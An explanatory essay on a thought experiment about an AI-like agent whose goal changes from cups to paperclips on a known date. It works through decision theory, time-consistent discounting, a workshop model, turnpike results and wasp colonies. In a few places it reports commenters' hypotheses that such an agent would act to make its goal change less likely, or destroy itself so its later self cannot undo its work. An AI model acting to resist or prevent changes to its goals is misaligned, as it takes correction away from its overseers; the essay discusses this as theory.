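# How a planning agent should prepare when its goal is due to change on a known date

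## What is the puzzle of the agent whose goal will change?

In decision theory, an agent is anything that chooses between actions by comparing their consequences, such as a person, a company or a computer program. The textbook agent has one goal that never changes, but the agent discussed here knows that its goal will change on a certain date. Before then, it has to decide how much effort to put into tools and factories that will be useful only after the change.

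An agent's goal is to make cups today, but it will change to making paperclips on a known date, here called the switch. Until then, the agent could keep making cups or start tooling up for paperclips. The sensible choice depends on which goal the agent uses to judge what happens after the switch, and everyday talk about goals leaves that vague.

### The thought experiment and its versions

A short version of the problem appeared in late 2024 in *Terminal goal vs Intelligence*, a post on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and artificial intelligence. Its author is most likely Donatas Lučiūnas. He signs a companion post as DL, and a commenter on *God vs AI scientifically*, which follows the same line of argument, calls him Donatas.

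A superintelligent agent has the goal of producing cups, but it knows that on New Year's Eve its goal will change to producing paperclips. The only action it can take is to start a paperclip factory. Does it start the factory now, at midnight as 2025 begins, or at some other time?

The paperclips come from an older example, the *Paperclip maximizer*, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to have as many paperclips as possible. It might turn the earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories. That AI would never revise its goal, because doing so would mean fewer paperclips. The cup agent has no choice about its goal. Its author stipulates that the goal will change and that the agent knows this beforehand.

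In the comments under the companion post, *Alignment is not intelligent*, he added a delay: the factory starts to produce paperclips six hours after the agent starts it. This makes 18:00 on 31 December a new possible answer. A later version, *GPT-5 vs AI Alignment*, moves the date to New Year 2026 and states that starting the factory has no effect on the production of cups. The earlier versions left this out, and it matters a good deal because it means the agent loses no cups by starting the factory.

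In a harsher variant, the new goal is the opposite of the old one. A paperclip maximiser knows that in one year it will want as few paperclips as possible. It must now make a decision that takes two years to carry out and that nobody can stop halfway. A commenter writing as Gerardus Mercator answered that the agent would follow its current goal. He also expected it to destroy itself after 0.99 years, so that its future self could not undo the work. Cups and paperclips conflict less, because an agent that wants cups has nothing against paperclips as such.

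### Some vocabulary

A utility function is a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for the outcomes that the agent ranks higher. For the cup agent the number might simply be how many cups it makes. Much can hang on the exact rule, however. Mercator, in an argument with the same author about paperclip maximisers, wrote one out in full. For a strategy S,

u(S) = ∫₀^∞ E[paperclips existing at time t | S] dt.

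The value of S is the number of paperclips the agent expects to exist at each future moment if it follows S, added up over all of time. Under this rule, a paperclip that lasts ten years is worth ten times as much as one that lasts a year. A rule that counted only how many paperclips were made would value both equally.

A plan specifies what the agent will do at each date from now to the end, such as "leave the factory alone until 18:00, then start it." An agent with a utility function scores each plan by the outcomes it expects and picks the plan with the highest score, or one of them if several tie.

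A final goal, which many writers call a "terminal" goal, is something an agent cares about for its own sake. *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals* gives fun and delicious food as examples. An instrumental goal is something the agent cares about because it helps to get something else. For example, people manufacture plastic because it is useful, not because they love making it.

Changes of instrumental goal are common and raise no puzzle. One commenter under *Alignment is not intelligent* imagined a person who hates chocolate but knows that their taste buds will change tomorrow and they will love it. It makes sense for this person to start collecting chocolate today, because their final goal, something like feeling good, stays the same and only the means change. In the cup puzzle, the final goal itself changes by stipulation, so the same reasoning does not automatically apply.

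To reason backward from a deadline, an agent subtracts the time each step takes, which gives the latest time it can start. If paperclips are due at midnight and the factory needs six hours, the agent must start it by 18:00. If the factory first needed a delivery of wire that took two hours, the agent would have to order the wire by 16:00. This calculation doesn't determine whether the agent cares about having paperclips at midnight.

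### Four answers, and what each assumes about "its goal"

People and chatbots have given four answers to the puzzle: now, 18:00, midnight, and that the agent has no preference. They disagree more about what the agent is trying to achieve than about how to reason.

One commenter on *Terminal goal vs Intelligence* suggested that the agent has a single goal that never changes, "cups until 2025, thenceforth paperclips". He compared it to an order for cups in the colour "grue", which means green until 2025 and blue from then on. The order stays the same even though the colour of the cups changes at New Year. A dated goal is an unchanging goal of this kind, which names what counts in each period. The commenter thought an agent with this goal should make cups for now and start the factory early enough for paperclips to come out when 2025 begins. With a six-hour delay, that means starting it at 18:00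 on New Year's Eve. *Terminal goal vs Intelligence* reports that ChatGPT and Gemini both picked this time.

18:00 is the latest the agent can start the factory without losing any paperclips. If starting early has no downside, the agent could also start it at noon, or a week earlier, and have exactly as many paperclips after midnight. With a dated goal, the agent has a reason to wait until 18:00 only if starting earlier means giving something up, such as cups.

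The same commenter allowed for an agent that nobody warns. Its unchanging final goal could be obedience, which means producing whatever it is told to produce. Cups and paperclips would then both be instrumental to that goal.

The answer "no preference" comes from reading the puzzle literally. Until New Year the agent wants cups, so it judges every outcome by cups, including outcomes after New Year. This is a present-goal agent. The commenter who raised the chocolate example guessed that the agent "doesn't care", since every starting time leads to the same number of cups. He then described the agent as a program that evaluates all options, chooses the one that leads to the most cups, and picks at random if several tie. Suppose the program learns that somebody will delete it at midnight and upload one that maximises paperclips. This news does not change the predicted number of cups under any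 option, so it cannot change the choice. Once the new program is running, it starts the factory, unless the factory is already on.

Claude picked midnight, the answer the author expected from people who disagree with him. This answer is close to "no preference" but is a stronger claim. A present-goal agent has no reason to start the factory before midnight and no reason to wait. If it breaks ties at random, it may well start the factory in November. Midnight is only the time by which the later self, the same agent acting on its new goal after the switch, would certainly have started it.

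Austin Long pointed out in a reply to the GPT-5 version that this indifference is fragile. If building the factory lowers the expected number of cups even slightly, the agent won't build it until its goal has changed. If some other action raises the number of cups slightly, the agent does that instead. It will also make the change of goal less likely if it can, because that too means more cups. Long added a case in which the agent doesn't build the factory because it can't predict its new goal, which could just as easily be to have as few paperclips as possible.

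Long's variants are more informative than the original. When preparation is free, a present-goal agent and an agent with a dated goal can both start the factory today, the first on a coin toss and the second to make paperclips in January, and an onlooker could not tell them apart. If preparing means making slightly fewer cups, only the agent with the dated goal will still start the factory.

The remaining answer is "now", which the author chose and also got from GPT-5. It assumes that the later goal already counts, because he thinks an agent should measure an outcome by the utility function in force when the outcome arrives. That view needs its own argument. He also made the more practical point that once the goal has changed, it is better to have some paperclips in stock than none. Whether that stock has value depends on the utility function. Under a rule like Mercator's, paperclips from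 December still exist in January and add to the total, so every hour of delay reduces it. If the rule counts only paperclips made after the switch, the December stock is worthless, and "now" does no better than 18:00. A commenter replied that having stock was "better from the future perspective" but irrelevant from the current one, which is what a present-goal agent would have to conclude.

"Now" may appeal to so many people for a simple reason. The commenter with the program suspected that the author was picturing an agent that has a variable called "utility" and tries to maximize its predicted value, whatever the variable measures at the time. Such an agent would prepare for paperclips, but its final goal was always a high number in that variable rather than cups.

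Another reader suggested that the agent could see itself as two agents, one that wants cups and ends with the year, and one that wants paperclips and begins with the next. In that case, he expected the first agent to sacrifice paperclip capacity for a few more cups. He also doubted that an agent whose final goal changes abruptly on a set date is rational, unless it has a single consistent preference that specifies the dates. A different reader thought the problem was badly posed, because the agent will ignore paperclips until 2025 if it has one goal but may prepare in advance if it has another. This seems right, since "its goal will change" could describe several different agents, and each answer is correct for one of them.

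The chatbots' answers are weak evidence for any of this. The author reports only one answer from each, and one of his critics objected that language models are bad at mathematics and that a persistent user can talk them into a lot of things. Their disagreement suggests that the wording encourages more than one answer, but it cannot show what an agent with a known utility function would do.

### What the author concluded

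He meant the puzzle to refute the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, stated this thesis with some caveats. It holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. For example, a highly intelligent agent could care only about cups.

The author defines intelligence as the ability to steer the future towards desired outcomes. The agent knows that from January the desired outcome will be as many paperclips as possible. He concludes that starting the factory now is intelligent, and that an agent that holds back because its goal is still cups is, to that extent, not intelligent. If that is correct, some goals are incompatible with a high level of intelligence. In the GPT-5 post he went further and concluded that alignment, the project of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, is impossible, because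 nobody can ensure that a system's goals never change.

Several commenters could not see the conflict. One questioned the word "desired", remarking that nobody in the story desires paperclips before New Year's Eve. Under another post on the subject, *Orthogonality Thesis seems wrong*, a commenter took the thesis to mean that for any specific goal, there can be an intelligent agent that has it. The cup agent counts against that only if an intelligent agent must give weight now to a goal it will have later, which is what the two sides dispute.

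*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* also attacks the thesis, but on different grounds. It argues against the strong form, the claim that an arbitrary goal creates no special difficulty for anyone who wants to build a superintelligence. According to the paper, goals that favour intelligence and open options have a Darwinian advantage among agents that compete and improve themselves. This argument is about which agents survive, and it does not depend on what the cup agent does on New Year's Eve.

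### The workshop

In the puzzle as posted, the agent never has to divide its effort, because it has one action and the action costs nothing. To ask how much an agent should prepare, one needs a case in which preparation uses up time that could have gone into cups. The workshop is a small example of this kind. An "item" in it is either a cup or a paperclip, and the rules are these:

- There are ten days. The switch comes after day 6, so that days 1 to 6 lie before it and days 7 to 10 after it.
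- Each day the agent has one day's labour, with which it can make one item by hand or build one machine. It cannot do both on the same day.
- A machine yields half an item a day, from the day after the agent builds it.
- Any machine can make cups or paperclips, and the agent can convert it from one to the other at no cost.

Suppose the agent builds a machine on day 1 and works by hand on day 2. It gets no items on day 1. On day 2 it gets one item from its own labour and half an item from the machine. If it builds a second machine on day 2 instead, it gets only half an item that day, but from day 3 the two machines together make one item a day while its labour is free for other work.

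Conversion is free, so any machine can make cups on day 6 and paperclips on day 7, or keep making cups if whoever is in charge of it on day 7 still wants them.

The rules do not specify what the agent is maximising. An agent with a dated goal counts the cups it makes on days 1 to 6 and the paperclips it makes on days 7 to 10. On day 1, a present-goal agent counts the cups it makes on all ten days and gives paperclips no value, even though it may know that from day 7 it will value only paperclips.

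## Is this one goal with dates in it, or a goal that changes?

Suppose two agents in the workshop build no machines. Each makes a cup a day by hand for six days, then a paperclip a day for four. "Cups until the switch, then paperclips" describes what both agents do, but on day 1 the agent with a dated goal wanted the last four items to be paperclips, while the present-goal agent wanted them to be cups. Telling the agents apart requires knowing how each ranked the later items before the switch.

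### Grue cups

The commenter who compared the goal to an order for grue cups wanted to show that a goal can mention a date without changing. The word "grue" comes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who defined it a little differently. *Bayes Slays Goodman's Grue* defines an object as grue if it is green and first observed before a time T, or blue and first observed after T. Every emerald seen before T is therefore both green and grue, so the same observations seem to support two predictions about the first emerald observed after T, that it will be green and that it will be blue. The forum version drops the observation condition and changes the colour at New Year.

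Goodman's device of building a date into a word's definition also works for goals. A "cuperclip" is a cup if the agent makes it by day 6, and a paperclip if the agent makes it later. An agent with the dated goal wants cuperclips every day. An agent that always wants cups, described in the same terms, wants cuperclips through day 6 and then stops wanting them. So we can learn little about whether a goal changes from whether its description mentions a date.

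*Divergent preferences and meta preferences*, a post on human values, reaches a similar conclusion. It combines two reward functions into one, with a term that selects between them depending on what an AI does. The post argues that no logical test can separate this combined reward from a more natural one, such as valuing pleasure. The two do differ in complexity, which matters to someone trying to learn a person's goals.

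The grue commenter went further in *Terminal goal vs Intelligence*, arguing that at a high enough level no goal ever changes, just as an autopilot keeps one goal while it flies from waypoint to waypoint. He added that how we describe the goal has no effect on what the AI does when new orders arrive. That is true in January, when both agents make paperclips. But the description matters in December, when an agent that wants cuperclips has a use for a paperclip factory and an agent that wants only cups does not.

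### A test with two dates

Two dates matter here: the date on which the agent judges an outcome, and the date on which the outcome arrives. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, give each its own place in the formula. Their agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 at every time step. At time k, it puts weight d(k,t) on the reward r(t) that arrives at time t, and it ranks its options by the expected value of

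V(k) = Σ d(k,t) · r(t), summed over all t from k onwards.

The agent can use different weights at different times. Lattimore and Hutter call the weights time-consistent if, in every possible environment, the policy that is best by the weights of one date is also best by the weights of any other date, for all the decisions that still lie ahead. Their Theorem 13 states that this holds exactly when, for each k, there is a number α(k) such that

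d(k,t) = α(k) · d(1,t) for every t from k onwards.

The agent may multiply all its weights by a common factor as time passes, but it cannot change their proportions. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017), which applies this condition to a planning program, adds that the factor must be positive.

One direction of the proof is short. If the agent multiplies every weight by the same positive number, it also multiplies every policy's score by that number, so the best policy stays the best.

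For the other direction, suppose the agent can choose between one reward at time t₁ and another at time t₂, sized so that it is indifferent at time 1. A time-consistent agent must still be indifferent at time k, so the ratio between the two weights must be the same as at time 1. This holds for any pair of dates, so all the weights must have changed by the same factor.

If the relative weights of two days change over time, the agent can abandon its own plan. Suppose it can take a reward of 0.2 on day 7 or 0.3 on day 8. On day 1 it weights the two days equally, so it plans to take the 0.3. On day 5 it gives day 7 twice the weight of day 8, so the 0.2 now scores 0.4 against 0.3, and the agent switches to the day 7 reward. The same rule applies to zero weights, so a reward that counted for nothing at the start cannot count for something later.

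### Strotz's result, and why dates are allowed

The economist Robert Strotz studied weights that depend only on delay, so that a reward five days away always has the same weight, whatever today's date is. In 1955 he showed that only geometric discounting is then time-consistent. Lattimore and Hutter derive this from their theorem in a few lines. Write f(n) for the weight on a reward n steps away, and compare the weights at time 2 with those at time 1. Theorem 13 requires

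f(t−2) = α · f(t−1) for every t from 2 onwards.

Each extra step of delay therefore divides the weight by the same number α. Setting γ = 1/α gives f(n) = f(0) · γⁿ, which is geometric discounting.

People often violate this. Many prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but 30 days later would rather have $100 today than $110 tomorrow. The hyperbolic discount formula f(n) = 1/(1+n), where n is the delay in days, produces this reversal. At first, the discounted value of the $110 is about 3.4 and that of the $100 is about 3.2. Thirty days later, the values are 55 and 100.

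Strotz's result covers only weights that depend on delay alone, so it doesn't rule out every goal with dates in it. Lattimore and Hutter show that a fixed lifetime, where the agent gives full weight to every reward before a certain calendar date and none to later rewards, is consistent. The agent's weights for the remaining dates never change, so α(k) is always 1.

If the agent always looks the same number of steps ahead (a constant horizon), it can keep putting off its reward forever. Suppose it cares only about the current step and the next one. It can stop now for a reward of 1/2, at the next step for 2/3, at the one after that for 3/4, and so on. The next reward is always larger, so the agent never stops and gets nothing.

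A dated goal resembles a fixed lifetime because it sets a last day for cups, and that day doesn't move as time passes. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) still uses weights of this general form, with one for each calendar date and a factor that rescales them.

*Non-Stationary Additive Utility and Time Consistency* (Drouhin, 2019) lets the satisfaction from a given amount of consumption change over time, as well as the weights. For a person's choices to be time-consistent, that satisfaction can depend on the date of consumption in almost any way, but the date of decision can only scale it by a common factor and add a term that consumption doesn't affect. Someone who always values summer consumption more than winter consumption can therefore be consistent. The theorem covers a single consumption good with smoothly varying utility, so it doesn't directly settle the case of cups and paperclips.

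### The weights in the workshop

Lattimore and Hutter's theorem also covers only one kind of reward, so it must be extended to cover the workshop. If each day is split in two, with any paperclips arriving in the morning and any cups in the afternoon, the two goods form a single stream of rewards and the theorem applies. On each day, the weights on all remaining cups and paperclips must equal the day-1 weights times one common factor. Separate factors for cups and paperclips would not be enough, because the agent could then reverse its choice between a cup and a paperclip.

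These are the weights of the two agents. A dash marks items that already lie in the past.

| Agent and date of judging | Cup, days 1–6 | Cup, days 7–10 | Paperclip, days 1–6 | Paperclip, days 7–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dated goal, on days 1–6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Dated goal, on days 7–10 | – | 0 | – | 1 |
| Present goal, on days 1–6 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Present goal, on days 7–10 | – | 0 | – | 1 |

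The dated-goal agent passes with a factor of 1, because its weights for days 7 to 10 are the same before and after the switch. The present-goal agent is consistent from day 1 to day 6 and from day 7 to day 10, but not across the switch. Its weight on later cups falls from 1 to 0 and its weight on later paperclips rises from 0 to 1, which is impossible to get by multiplying 0 by any factor.

A dated goal also needs a weight, w, that sets the value of one item relative to the other. The table uses w = 1, but any positive w passes the test, because only paperclips count after the switch and changing w to 1 multiplies everything that still counts by the same factor. For the same reason, w can't be inferred from what the agent does after the switch, although it may affect how much the agent prepares beforehand.

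It may still feel as though the dated goal changes, and in one sense it does. Drouhin describes three properties that Halevy (2015) distinguished:

- Time consistency: the agent's choice for a given future date does not depend on when it makes that choice, unless it learns something new.
- Stationarity: on any one day of judging, moving two outcomes later by the same amount never reverses their order.
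- Time invariance: moving the day of judging and both outcomes later by the same amount never reverses their order.

Halevy proved that any two of stationarity, time consistency and time invariance imply the third. The dated-goal agent is time-consistent but neither stationary nor time-invariant. On day 1 it prefers a cup in two days to a paperclip in two days, and on day 6 it prefers the paperclip. The present-goal agent is stationary, because on any given day it ranks cups and paperclips the same way for every future date, but it is neither time-consistent nor time-invariant. People who say that the goal "changes" may mean that it is not time-invariant, and in that sense both agents have changing goals.

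### What an inconsistent agent can lose

Failing the test need not cost much. Lattimore and Hutter measure the cost as regret. This is the value, by the weights of day 1, that the agent loses by doing whatever seems best at each date instead of keeping to its original plan. Their Theorem 15 gives an upper limit:

regret ≤ ε + D(1,t) + D(1,2) + D(2,3) + … + D(t−1,t).

D(j,k) is the sum of the absolute differences between the weights the agent uses at times j and k, taken over the dates that are still in the future at both times. The time t is late enough that the original plan has at most ε of expected value left. If the weights hardly change, the regret must be small, so an agent that rounds its geometric discount weights loses little. Lattimore and Hutter also construct a case in which the regret almost reaches the limit.

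In the workshop, a present-goal agent that works only by hand plans to make ten cups, and four are still unmade when its goal changes on day 7. If it only began to value a paperclip at a hundredth of a cup, the theorem would limit its loss to 0.04 cups. But the actual change lowers four weights on cups by 1 and raises four weights on paperclips by 1, so the limit is 8 cups. That is more than the four cups left in the plan, so the theorem doesn't rule out losing all of them, and the agent does lose all four, finishing with six.

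An agent that foresees this loss can plan for what its later self will do. Lattimore and Hutter prove that an equilibrium plan always exists under their assumptions, though there may be several. They recommend avoiding the situation by giving the agent time-consistent weights. A designer can follow that advice, but the cup agent can't because it has no control over its change of goal.

### New information and new means

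Agents also drop plans for reasons unrelated to their goals. Suppose a fire destroys a machine on day 4 and the agent goes back to working by hand. In Lattimore and Hutter's definition, a policy specifies an action after every possible history, including one with a fire, so the agent is still following its policy even though an observer sees it do something new. Drouhin leaves uncertainty out of his model for a similar reason. A rational person who faces random shocks revises their spending all the time, so revision alone proves nothing about their goals.

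A change of means can look even more like the switch. If a trader gives three cups for every paperclip from day 7, an agent that only ever wants cups would start making paperclips that day and would have good reason to prepare beforehand. Its weights stay at 1 for cups and 0 for paperclips throughout. To detect a real change of goal, one has to hold the agent's information and the available trades fixed, then check whether it ranks a cup and a paperclip for day 8 differently on day 7 than it did on day 1.

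### Does a changing goal break the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms?

A commenter on *Terminal goal vs Intelligence* doubted that the agent was rational because he thought its "time-discontinuous utility function" failed the von Neumann-Morgenstern requirements.

The requirements are four axioms about how an agent ranks gambles:

- Completeness: it can compare any two gambles.
- Transitivity: if it ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C.
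- Independence: mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, does not reverse their order.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose rankings satisfy these axioms ranks gambles by the expected value of some utility function.

This theorem applies to an agent's ranking at a single time. The present-goal agent ranks gambles by expected cups on day 1 and by expected paperclips on day 7. Each ranking satisfies all four axioms, and no axiom compares the two. The dated-goal agent is a simpler case, since its goal is an ordinary utility function over ten-day histories. The jump at the switch does not violate continuity, because that axiom is about probabilities rather than dates.

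So the objection fails as stated, but the commenter could replace it with a better one about exploitation. Suppose a present-goal agent doesn't foresee its change of goal and owns claims to two cups and two paperclips, all for delivery on day 10. On day 6 a trader offers one more cup for both paperclips, and the agent accepts. On day 7 the trader offers one paperclip for all three cups, and the agent accepts. It now has one paperclip and no cups, which is worse by either goal than what it started with. The dated-goal agent would refuse the first trade, because a cup on day 10 is worth nothing to it.

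Selden and Wei (2015), in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, confirm that consumers with changing tastes can generally be exploited in this way, but they also find exceptions. In one example, a consumer spends half her wealth in the first of three periods, whether or not she foresees that her tastes will change. Everything she buys fits a single unchanging utility function, though not the one she started with, and no sequence of market trades can impoverish her.

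Even where the exploitation works, it may not prove that the agent is irrational. If a cup lover left the claims to a paperclip lover, the trader could make the same profit from the two of them, and neither would have made a mistake by their own goal. To call the single agent irrational, one has to add a requirement that its goals agree over time, which may be reasonable but doesn't follow from the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms.

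## With one dated goal, when should the agent start to build?

An agent with a dated goal ranks the remaining items the same way on day 7 as it did on day 1, so it can schedule all ten days on the first morning and keep to that schedule. A commenter on *Terminal goal vs Intelligence* suggested that an agent with such a consistent preference could work out an exchange rate between the two goods and "just do the math". In the workshop, that rate is the weight w, the number of cups that the agent, before the switch, values as much as one paperclip made after it.

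### Solving the workshop

If the agent builds a machine on day d, at any time before the switch, it gives up the cup it could have made by hand that day. In return it gets half a cup on each remaining day up to day 6, which comes to (6 − d)/2 cups, and half a paperclip on each of days 7 to 10, which comes to 2 paperclips. It gains by building if

(6 − d)/2 + 2w > 1, or equivalently d < 4 + 4w.

If d equals 4 + 4w, the agent breaks even and can do either. It can decide each day separately because no machine affects another's cost or output.

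The 4 at the start of the rule comes from cups alone. A machine needs two days of work to make up for the cup lost by building it, so day 4 is the break-even day for an agent that wants nothing after day 6. Each of the four paperclip days moves the break-even day w days later.

| Weight w | Builds before the switch | Tie | Cups made | Paperclips made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | days 1–3 | day 4 | 9 | 10.5 |
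| 1/4 | days 1–4 | day 5 | 9 | 12.5 |
| 1/2 | days 1–5 | day 6 | 8.5 | 14.5 |
| 1 | days 1–6 | none | 7.5 | 16.5 |

These totals assume that the agent breaks ties by making a cup by hand, and that it builds one more machine on day 7, which it should do for any positive w. By then a day's labour is worth one paperclip, and a machine built on day 7 makes one and a half by the end of day 10. A machine built on day 8 would only break even.

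The agent with w = 1/4 therefore builds for four days, makes cups by hand on days 5 and 6, and goes back to building on day 7. It resumes building because a day spent building gives up a cup on day 6 but only a paperclip on day 7, and this agent values a paperclip at a quarter of a cup.

The agent with w = 1 builds six machines by day 6. It would have built three of them for the sake of cups alone, so only the other three are preparation for the switch. Building those three leaves it with 1.5 fewer cups in total and six more paperclips. An agent with any weight above 1/2 builds the same six machines, because there are no more days before the switch to build on. An agent with w = 0 gives no weight to anything after day 6, which makes it different from a present-goal agent, which still wants cups on days 7 to 10.

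### Tools that make only paperclips

Suppose the workshop's machines can't make cups, like the factory in the original puzzle. Building a machine then means one fewer cup and two more paperclips, whether the agent builds it on day 1 or day 6, so it is worth building if w is more than 1/2. In that case, the agent spends all six days building and makes no cups. If w is less than 1/2, it builds no machines before the switch. If the agent needs only one machine, it does equally well building it on any of the six days.

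A machine's start-up time sets a latest date for building it. Suppose a machine first produces three days after the agent builds it, instead of one. A machine built on day 4 is ready on day 7 and still makes two paperclips, but one built on day 5 makes 1.5 and one built on day 6 makes only 1. An agent with w = 3/4 would build on day 5 but make a cup on day 6, because a machine built on day 6 would be worth only three quarters of a cup to it. Day 4 here corresponds to 18:00 on New Year's Eve in the original puzzle.

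Starting early can also leave the agent worse off. Let w be 1, let the start-up time be one day again, and suppose that storing an idle machine before the switch loses the agent 0.4 cups a day. After subtracting the cup given up to build it, a machine built on day 6 is worth 1 cup. One built on day 5 is worth 0.6, one built on day 4 is worth 0.2, and one built on day 3 loses 0.2. The agent therefore makes cups for three days and then builds for three, the reverse of the order it would follow if machines could make cups.

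Wear has a similar effect. If a machine loses a fifth of its output every day, even when idle, one built on day 6 makes about 1.48 paperclips after the switch, one built on day 5 about 1.18, and one built on day 4 about 0.94. With w = 1 and no storage costs, the agent builds only on days 5 and 6. If the machines could also make cups, the same wear would not delay the agent. A machine built on day 1 would make about 2.2 items before the end of day 10, most of them cups, so it would be well worth building.

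In all these solutions, the agent spends either all of a day building or none of it. Diminishing returns can lead it to split its time between building and making cups. Suppose each extra paperclip-only machine is less productive than the one before, perhaps because the machines share a supply of wire. The first makes 2 paperclips after the switch, the second 1.6, the third 1.2 and the fourth 0.8. With w = 1, the agent builds three machines and spends its other three days on cups. If returns also diminish within each day, so that an afternoon of building achieves less than a morning, the agent may do some of both every day.

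### Machines that make machines

So far, machines have made only cups and paperclips. If they can also make more machines, starting early is worth much more, because the first machine helps build the second and both help build the third.

Let y be the agent's output in items per day, and let u be the share of output that it reinvests at a given moment. Each item reinvested raises output by g items per day, so

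dy/dt = g · u · y.

If all output goes back into machines, output grows at the rate g. The agent wants to make as many items as possible by time T, so it maximises the total of (1 − u) · y over the whole period. For now, every item counts equally.

The standard tool for such problems is Pontryagin's maximum principle. It tracks a quantity v(t), the number of items that one item reinvested at time t will eventually bring in if the agent plans well from then on. At each moment, the best u is the one that maximises

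H = (1 − u) · y + v · u · y = y · [1 + u · (v − 1)].

This expression is a straight line in u, so the best choice is almost always at one end of u's range. The agent reinvests everything if v is above 1 and nothing if v is below 1. Control theorists call this a bang-bang solution.

We can find v by working backwards from T. A machine acquired at the very end makes nothing, so v(T) = 0 and the agent must finish by producing. During this last phase, one reinvested item would bring in g items a day for the time that remains, so v = g · (T − t). This reaches 1 when T − t = 1/g, which is the time a machine takes to make as many items as were used to acquire it. At earlier times v is higher still, because the extra output can itself be reinvested. The agent should therefore reinvest everything until 1/g before the end, then produce.

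Huong (2020), in *Optimal Economic Growth Problems with High Values of Total Factor Productivity*, proves a more general version for an economy that chooses between saving and consumption. Here A is the output from each unit of capital, σ is the growth rate of the labour force, which thins out the capital available to each worker, and λ is the rate at which society discounts later consumption. If A is greater than σ + λ, the best plan is to save everything until a time ρ before the end and then consume everything, with

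ρ = ln[A / (A − σ − λ)] / (σ + λ).

As σ and λ approach zero, ρ approaches 1/A, which is the simple rule. In one of Huong's examples, A is 0.4, σ is 0.1, λ is 0.2 and the plan runs for 8 units of time. The economy should then stop building about 4.6 units before the end, compared with 2.5 under the simple rule. The economy should never build if the plan is shorter than ρ or if A is less than σ + λ.

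In the workshop, g is 1/2, and a machine takes two days to produce as much as was used to build it. Suppose machines can build machines, and the agent can build fractions of a machine. If the agent uses all its output to build more machines, its output rises by half each day, from 1 on day 1 to 1.5 on day 2 and about 17 on day 8.

With w = 1, the agent should build from day 1 to day 7, break even on day 8 and make paperclips to the end. This schedule depends on the last day, not on the date of the switch. Building continues past the switch because a machine can make up for what it took to build well within the four days that follow. The agent finishes with about 51 paperclips and no cups.

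Reinvesting one item on day 6 yields 2.25 more paperclips by the end, so the agent makes cups that day only if w, the weight on paperclips, is less than 4/9. With w = 1/4, it builds for five days, makes about 7.6 cups on day 6, builds again on day 7, and then makes about 34 paperclips.

The agent's choice depends heavily on how long the period after the switch lasts. If the agent had 20 paperclip days instead of four, an item reinvested on day 6 would lead to about 1,478 paperclips. The agent would then make no cups in the first six days, even though cups are its goal for those days, unless it valued a paperclip at less than 1/1,478 of a cup. A real factory would run short of steel, space or wire long before it grew this much, so this result is best read as a warning about assuming unlimited growth.

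### The turnpike

In 1958, the economists Robert Dorfman, Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow studied the similar problem of how a planner should accumulate capital to end with as much as possible of a specified mix of goods. They found that over a long enough period, the planner should spend most of the time growing whichever mix grows fastest, even if nobody wants that mix at the end.

They compared this to driving. A turnpike is a fast toll road with a network of minor roads beside it. A driver may do best to stay on the minor roads for a short trip, but a long trip justifies a detour to the turnpike, "even if this means adding a little mileage at either end."

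Trélat and Zuazua (2025), in *Turnpike in optimal control and beyond*, give an exact theorem for a different class of problems, in which the system is linear and the planner pays a quadratic cost for straying from a target. The turnpike here is the best steady state, the one the planner would choose if nothing ever had to change. Let a and b be the distances of the required start and finish from that state. If the total time T is long enough, the distance of the best path from the turnpike at time t is at most

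C · (a + b) · (e^(−νt) + e^(−ν(T−t))),

where C and ν are positive constants that do not depend on a, b or T. The first exponential is large only near the start and the second only near the end. If ν is 0.5 per day, then halfway through a 100-day plan the two add up to about 3 parts in 100 billion. Halfway through a ten-day plan they add up to about 0.16, which may leave plenty of room to wander.

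The proof also suggests a simple plan that is nearly as good as the best one. The planner steers to the turnpike, stays there, and leaves it just in time to reach the required finish.

For the cup agent, the fastest-growing equipment might be machine tools, which make neither cups nor paperclips but can make the machines for both. Over a long enough period, the agent should mostly build machine tools and convert to paperclip equipment late. An agent that had to make spoons after the switch would do much the same until near the end, so an agent that doesn't yet know its new goal can still start preparing. The ten-day workshop is probably too short for this to matter, and Trélat and Zuazua's theorem doesn't directly apply to it because its goal is linear.

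### Wasps and bees

Macevicz and Oster (1976) modelled when a wasp colony that lives for one summer should stop growing. At the end of the season every member dies except the young queens, who can found new colonies in spring. Workers gather food and help raise more workers, but only the reproductives (queens and males) carry the colony's genes into the next year. In workshop terms, workers are the machines and reproductives are the final product.

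*Elements of Optimal Control Theory* works through their model. If the colony puts all its effort into workers, each worker adds b new ones per day, and workers die at a rate μ. The best policy is to raise only workers until

T + ln(1 − μ/b)/μ,

and only reproductives from then until the season ends at T. The logarithm is negative, so this date falls before T. If workers never died, it would be T − 1/b, the same rule as for the machines. Mortality moves it earlier, because a worker raised late may not live long enough to repay the effort.

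Sources differ on how closely real colonies follow the model's policy. *Elements of Optimal Control Theory* states that they follow it closely and that their timing is nearly optimal. Mitesser, Weissel and colleagues (2007), in *Adaptive dynamic resource allocation in annual eusocial insects*, are more cautious and list wasps, bumble bees and sweat bees that move gradually from raising workers to raising reproductives. Their best-documented case is the sweat bee *Lasioglossum malachurum*, which researchers near Würzburg observed day by day in five colonies. They estimate a season of 50 foraging days, in which each worker provisions 0.15 eggs a day and survives each day with probability 0.95. With these numbers, the formula puts the change about eight days before the season ends, but the actual colonies spend a period raising both kinds of offspring.

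Mitesser and colleagues concluded that hedging against an uncertain season, a common explanation for what *L. malachurum* bees do, is probably not the right one. When they let the length of the season vary from year to year in the model, more variation moved the change earlier, but the change remained abrupt unless the variation was extreme.

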